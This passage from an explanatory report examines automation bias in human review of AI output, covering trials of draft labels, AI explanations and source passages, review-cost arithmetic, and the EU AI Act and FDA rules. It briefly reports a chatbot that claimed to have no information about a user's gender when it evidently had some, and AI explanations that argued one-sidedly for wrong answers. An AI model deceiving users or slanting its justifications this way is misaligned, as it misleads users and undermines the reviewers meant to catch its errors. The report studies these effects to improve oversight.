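| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people with the AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people with the article and 19% for people with the passages. The AI explanation group's overall accuracy was still similar because most answers were right, and they accepted nearly all of those. They were also as confident as the other groups, and had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article).

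In signal detection terms, the explanation mostly changed people's readiness to object. Sensitivity (d′) is between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, while the criterion is 0.35 with the article, 0.07 with the passages and 1.16 with the explanation. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages. Some explanations also included a statement that the answer was wrong, so the AI itself may have found some of the errors that people in this group caught.

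Checking 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, would take someone with the full article about 76 minutes, and they would accept eight of the wrong answers. With the passages, they would need 55 minutes and accept six wrong answers, but they would reject about five more correct answers than with the full article. With the AI explanation, they would need 42 minutes and accept 18 wrong answers. The passages seem worth using, but the explanation seems worth using only if errors do little harm.

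The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI explanation. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. A model instructed to find mistakes would presumably have done less harm. Still, office workers often ask a chatbot to explain its own answer, and its reply may be just as one-sided.

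Passages can also leave out what the reader needs. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the people with passages wasn't statistically significant. A few lines from the delivery log could show that the late-delivery rate is 14%, not 4%, but the manager would need more of the log to see that the supplier has recently got worse. The researchers also excluded people who hardly opened the supporting material, so the results show how well each aid works when people use it, not how many busy managers would use it.

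### When overall accuracy hides missed errors

In the document-checking trial, people with the AI explanation missed most of the errors, but this barely showed in their overall accuracy. A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem with two other kinds of AI help. In that study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction.

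Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each kind of help. The researchers took the most common answer in each set of three. For the first kind of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The suggestions appeared in random order, and people couldn't see which one the model preferred. For the second, Google's Gemini model split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit.

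The researchers then divided the questions according to whether the same model, working alone, had answered them correctly. The table shows how often people were right. (The first row follows from the study's published totals.)

| Questions | No help | Sonnet's suggestions | No help | Gemini's part-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model got right | 76.2% | 83.5% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| The model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
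| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, changed little with help because two larger changes almost cancelled out. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get about 653 right and 347 wrong. Its suggestions would lead people to answer about 48 more of the 653 correctly and about 56 fewer of the 347. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people had become much less likely to be right when the AI was wrong.

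People without help never saw the AI's answers. They answered the questions themselves, and were right 36.7% of the time when Sonnet was wrong. The fall to 20.6% is therefore a difference between working independently and working with AI suggestions, and isn't quite a fall in the detection rate.

Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, because they recruited people for each condition separately and can't establish that assignment was random. The advice people saw could also differ from the answer the model gave alone, particularly on two sets of questions where the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping. Differences between the people in each group could explain some of the drop. But the drop was similar for both kinds of help, and in each case it was several times larger than its margin of error.

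The results varied a lot by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 percentage points. On detailed plans for a household robot, people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's part-answers. Judgements of the safe plans improved, but a company that cares most about stopping dangerous actions would have been better off without the help.

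A list of alternatives may not keep people thinking. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list seldom picked the right one. On questions about deception, they did so 11% of the time.

In one case, a chatbot had given a user health information that made sense only if the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people without help called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both that interpretation and an argument that the chatbot had told the truth, and two of the three people with help chose the latter.

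Fuller arguments may work better than short reasons. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, and tested several simple ways of helping them check it. None had an overall advantage, but in one of the two studies, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate where the model was wrong.

On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of working out answers themselves. Breaking an analysis into steps can also make one opinion look like several pieces of evidence. In a comparison of two chatbot replies, Gemini's answers to a series of questions all favoured the reply it chose. All three people with this help agreed with it, whereas the three people without help chose the other reply.

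Experience in a field may not prevent this. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce published results. Teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it on any measure, and tended to find fewer of the major errors.

People's independent answers are worth protecting because people and the AI tend to make different mistakes. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. On another 12.7%, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to choose would have scored 78%. Nobody knows how to make that choice reliably, and the methods that Shi and colleagues tried gained almost nothing on average. Even a perfect method would gain less if people had already adopted the AI's mistakes.

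Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. The passages in the document-checking trial worked in much the same way.

### Opinion, behaviour and detection

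The flattery warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, much as Atlassian's "Early Draft" label changed how finished a proposal seemed. There is no good evidence that the warnings changed what people would do. The assumptions question got more people to reconsider their first judgement, at least before statistical adjustment. The AI's explanations, suggestions and part-answers affected behaviour most, and they made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

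No measure clearly improved detection. The assumptions question is a reasonable candidate if the reversed model turns out to be a coding mistake. Retrieved passages had the best figures. People caught 81% of wrong answers with them and 74% with the full article, but a gap that size could easily be chance, and people also rejected more correct answers with the passages. There is firmer evidence that the passages saved over a quarter of the time, without any sign that people caught fewer errors.

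## Choosing labels and review steps for a product or workplace

Anyone who builds or buys an AI writing tool has to make these choices before better trials are available, because every output needs a heading, a layout and a rule about who approves it. The table compares six options.

| Choice | How it could help | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the output a draft | Readers see it as unfinished and feel freer to criticise it | Weak: it changed opinions, with no published figure for errors caught | Almost nothing, but possibly more needless objections |
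| Make it look less finished | Readers change more of it, and plain wording is easier to follow | Moderate for changes made, one trial for flaws missed | Readers may think it careless |
| Ask for specific criticism | Points the reader at something they might skip | Promising but inconsistent | Time on every output, and attention drawn away from other faults |
| Separate facts from recommendations | Shows which parts a record can settle | Indirect | More thinking for the reader |
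| Show sources and doubts beside each claim | Makes checking quicker | Fairly good for sources, little for marked doubts | Claims with no mark may look safe |
| Stop people skipping review | Makes sure that a step happens | Weak, since people can complete a step without reading | Delay on outputs that were right |

### The heading and the finish

Adding the word "draft" takes so little effort that weak evidence is enough to justify it, provided somebody is going to review the text. But the word doesn't tell the reader what to do. On the supplier memo, "Late-delivery rate not yet checked against the log" would give the manager a specific task, and she could delete the line once she had done it. Atlassian tested only a general label, so it's a guess that a specific one would work better. Either kind of label has to be true when the reader sees it. One of the San Diego drafts included a statement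 that a physician had reviewed it before any physician had, which is worse than having no label.

Atlassian recommends that people who want meaningful feedback send the unpolished version, because colleagues can read and respond to it faster. If a plain memo takes four minutes to review, a polished one would take about two and a half minutes longer, based on the 62% increase Atlassian measured, and the reviewer would catch fewer flaws. An employer can avoid some of the extra time and missed flaws by cutting the business language and keeping headings that show the steps of the argument. A document for customers may still need polish, but that can wait until after the review. Somebody should then compare the polished text with the approved version, since an AI can change the meaning of a sentence while tidying it.

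### Questions for the reviewer

A general request for feedback may produce comments on tone. A specific question, such as "Does this rate match the log for the last six months?", points the manager to a fact and the record to check it against. The trials of forced questions offer some support for asking about assumptions, but a precise question can also narrow her attention. While confirming the rate, she may not notice that the memo never mentions the supplier's finances. A company can reduce this risk by basing its questions on mistakes it has already found in the tool's output, including omissions, and by updating the questions as the mistakes change.

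Separating facts from recommendations should help because readers check them differently. They can check the 14% rate against the delivery log, but the log can't settle whether to renew the contract. But a memo with only these two parts would leave out the choice to average deliveries over three years, which is neither a fact nor a recommendation and may decide the outcome. In Anthropic's trial, the agent most clearly influenced choices of this kind. The security analysts often struck out the AI's recommendation and kept the investigation behind it, so separating the two could even encourage people to question only the recommendation. A better layout would add a third part listing the choices of method and what the conclusion would be under the main alternative.

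The software could also hide the recommendation until the manager has written her own. That protects her independent judgment, but it takes longer and makes the tool less convenient.

### Sources, doubts and rough drafts

Sources are the easiest of these features to justify because, in the document-checking trial, showing people relevant passages saved time with no sign that they caught fewer errors. The passages should come from the record itself, since people in that trial who were given an AI's explanation instead of passages accepted most of the wrong answers.

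Doubts are harder to show, because the AI has to recognise them. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, propose raising doubts before the AI has done most of the work. The Google DeepMind researchers asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. They gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI rigid, detailed steps because they expected it to misjudge what they meant and carry on anyway. The professionals also acknowledged that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start.

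Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI begin with a rough draft. For a literature review, this might be a bulleted list of themes or a single finished paragraph showing the intended depth and tone. The AI would add comments that mark where it is unsure and point out alternatives, partly to stop the user from fixating on its first idea. The user would correct the draft before the AI spent hours on the full task.

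This draft is unfinished, unlike many documents labeled "draft", which are often complete. For the supplier memo, the AI might send an outline and ask in a comment whether to average late deliveries over three years or six months. The manager would then face the choice while it was still easy to change. In Anthropic's trial, the agent seldom presented the other side unprompted, and a comment like this would present it by default.

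The proposal is untested, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge, and the professionals in the study wrote instructions without running them. Its main weakness is that the AI won't comment on errors it doesn't detect, such as misreading 14% as 4%. The manager may then assume that passages without comments are correct, the same mistake Skitka's students made when their flight aid gave no alert. Axon's placeholders in police reports have this limitation too. A company could test for it by planting errors in marked and unmarked passages, then checking whether the comments make people miss more errors in the unmarked ones.

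Reading the comments also takes attention. The professionals wanted a lot of control but did not want to manage the AI constantly, so a draft with 30 comments would probably annoy them, and they might stop reading the comments.

### When extra review is worth the time

Suppose a company's AI produces 1,000 memos a month, 50 of them flawed. Reviewers currently catch 40% of the flawed memos, or 20. Spending two more minutes on each memo would raise that to 60%, or 30. The company would catch 10 more flawed memos a month for 2,000 extra minutes of review, or 200 minutes for each additional one.

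It could instead give the extra time only to the riskiest 200 memos. If these contain 30 of the flaws, then with the same improvement reviewers would catch six more flaws in 400 extra minutes, or about 67 minutes per additional flaw.

| Memos given two extra minutes | Flaws in them | Extra flaws caught | Extra minutes | Minutes per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
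| Riskiest 200 | 30 | 6 | 400 | 67 |
| Other 800 | 20 | 4 | 1,600 | 400 |

The last row is the one to use when deciding whether to review everything. If a missed flaw typically takes the company five hours to fix, the average of 200 minutes per flaw caught makes reviewing all 1,000 memos look worthwhile. But in the other 800 memos, each flaw would take 400 minutes to catch and catching it would save only 300. If a missed flaw takes two hours to fix, the average makes no extra review look worthwhile, even though reviewing the riskiest 200 memos would save more time than it takes.

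Reserving the extra review time for the riskiest memos could also limit needless objections. If the extra time led reviewers to object to another 2% of the correct memos, they would raise 19 more objections across all 1,000 memos, but only about three among the riskiest 200.

The time saved depends entirely on how the memos are ranked. If the 200 memos were chosen at random, they would contain about ten flaws, and the extra time would catch two of them, which is again 200 minutes per flaw caught. Ranking memos by the consequences of an error is safer than ranking them by the AI's own confidence, because a person can judge the consequences without knowing whether the memo is wrong. Using the AI's confidence takes no extra work, but it fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Axon's default settings for police reports go by consequences, disabling the tool for felonies and arrests. A company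 could also thoroughly check a random sample of the low-risk memos, though with one flaw in every 40, the sample would have to be large to reveal much.

Showing better evidence beside the text could reduce review time further. If it saved the same share of time as the passages in the document-checking trial, a two-minute review would take about 86 seconds, and catching each extra flaw among the riskiest memos would take 48 minutes instead of 67. Even with extra review of every memo, 20 of the 50 flaws would get through, so a company that can't accept that many needs a better AI or a different task for it.

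If the software requires review of all 1,000 memos, people will spend most of their review time on the memos with the fewest errors to find, and they will learn to click through the step. For low-risk memos, a "Sent without review" button may be better than a compulsory "I have reviewed this" box, because the company then knows which memos nobody read. For the riskiest memos, the software should require a step that a person can't finish without checking. For example, the manager might have to enter the late-delivery rate from the log before she could see the memo's figure, and the software could compare the two.

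### Whether people stop noticing a label

People could stop noticing a label that appears on every memo. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) raise the same concern about public notices that disclose AI-made content. According to *Label Me This* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the guidelines advise companies to design disclosures to avoid "habituation effects", also known as banner blindness. This is a regulator's caution, not a measured effect.

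The label trials covered so far can't show whether a label loses its effect as people get used to it. Atlassian's reviewers saw "Early Draft" on only one proposal. Skitka's participants saw "Verify" beside every instruction, but the word may never have increased checking. An experiment would show habituation if a label improved checking in the first week but no longer did by, say, the tenth.

Some evidence suggests that people become less watchful with repeated use of AI, whatever the label. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

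Reviewers may ignore a label because they no longer notice it, or because they have sensibly concluded that checking rarely turns anything up. A brighter colour or a new position on the page would help only in the first case. In the example above, a manager who catches 40% of flaws finds one in about 2% of the memos she reviews, so she has roughly a two-in-three chance of finding nothing in her first 20. Among the riskiest 200 memos, that chance falls to about 29%, so labelling only those would give her more reason to keep checking.

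If the company labels only some memos, a manager could assume that somebody has checked the rest. Jones Walker mentions research on misinformation warnings that found an "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled content more credible once some false content carries a warning. The company could avoid this by giving every memo a small, plain status line and keeping specific warnings for the risky ones, though this combination would need testing too.

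### Who is responsible for a draft

Calling an output a draft can also shift the blame for its errors. If the memo is wrong, the software maker can say it supplied only a draft, and the employer can point to the manager's signature, even if she had two minutes to read the memo and no access to the log. Spatola makes this objection to government policies that rely on a human reviewer. Officials can be formally responsible while workload and productivity targets push them to accept the AI's output, a result he calls "procedural theater".

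Lack of knowledge can be as serious an obstacle to checking as lack of time. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an appeal against a tax bill may have all weekend to read it and still be unable to tell whether it cites the right rule. Calling the letter a "draft" warns them that it may be wrong but doesn't help them check it.

The label "draft" is still accurate, because the AI's text may be wrong and nobody has yet taken responsibility for it. Calling the same text an analysis would give the overworked manager less warning of errors and no more time to check for them. Calling it a draft also keeps the decision with a person, who can explain it afterwards and may have information the AI lacks, as the security analysts did about students' computers. Similarly, under California's police law, the first AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

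This is a good defence of the word but not of the working conditions. If the manager can't send the memo back without missing her targets, her employer has in effect decided that nobody will check it, and "Unreviewed AI output" would be a more accurate heading. Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and making sure that they can overrule it in practice. Both are the responsibility of the organisation, which also sets the number of memos per hour.

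### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides this responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and education. They probably wouldn't cover the supplier memo.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system informs or recommends decisions that people make. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent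 people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias rather than prevention. The duty also falls only on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and has organisational as well as technical causes. For example, a hiring tool could display a good warning to a recruiter who has 300 applications to clear by Friday and might not have time to act on it. The deployer does, however, have to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

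Enforcement would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving automation bias in a particular case often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. For a rejected job applicant, that question may have no answer. They suggest having the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least direct providers to evidence about which interventions work.

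As the European Commission reads these rules, a provider can't escape them by calling its output a draft for human review. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a requirement for human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. A system can qualify for one exemption if it only does preparatory work for an assessment, such as giving an official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Another exemption covers AI that improves work a person has already completed, such as a text they have drafted, so an AI that writes the first version for a person to edit would not qualify under it.

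The guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation in May 2026 also address disclaimers. If a provider's examples and marketing promote a high-risk use, excluding that use in the terms of service isn't enough. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate fairly clearly that the system's role in the decision matters more than its label.

Article 14 has been enacted but does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design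 changes significantly, so a recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the one on quality management and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

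Another part of the Act already sets a demanding standard for review. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. In Jones Walker's account of the guidelines, the review must at least check the facts, and "cursory editorial approval" doesn't count. If an AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. California's exemption for reviewed patient messages doesn't set a minimum standard for the review.

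### The FDA's test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, software that supports doctors' decisions isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that it must aim to let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It must also work with medical information, support or provide recommendations to health professionals, and not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body or from lab tests.

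*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), links the last criterion to automation bias and, like the cockpit research, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. The FDA reasons that the bias gets worse when people must act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion, however well it explains its output.

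For other software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the system works, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first. These details are more useful for checking than a general reminder about bias because the doctor can compare the output against them.

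One example in the guidance closely resembles draft framing. Software turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, to be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against that software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the same software also analysed the scan, the FDA would regulate it as a device, even with the same instruction to review and revise.

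The current version of the FDA's guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. It replaced a 6 January version, which had superseded the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the FDA's overall approach, and left open which decisions count as time-critical.

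The criterion concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if doctors seldom look at the evidence. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design meets it. The agency also seems to count time pressure only when the medical decision is urgent, but a doctor with 40 routine recommendations to approve before going home may have as little time for each one as a doctor in an emergency.
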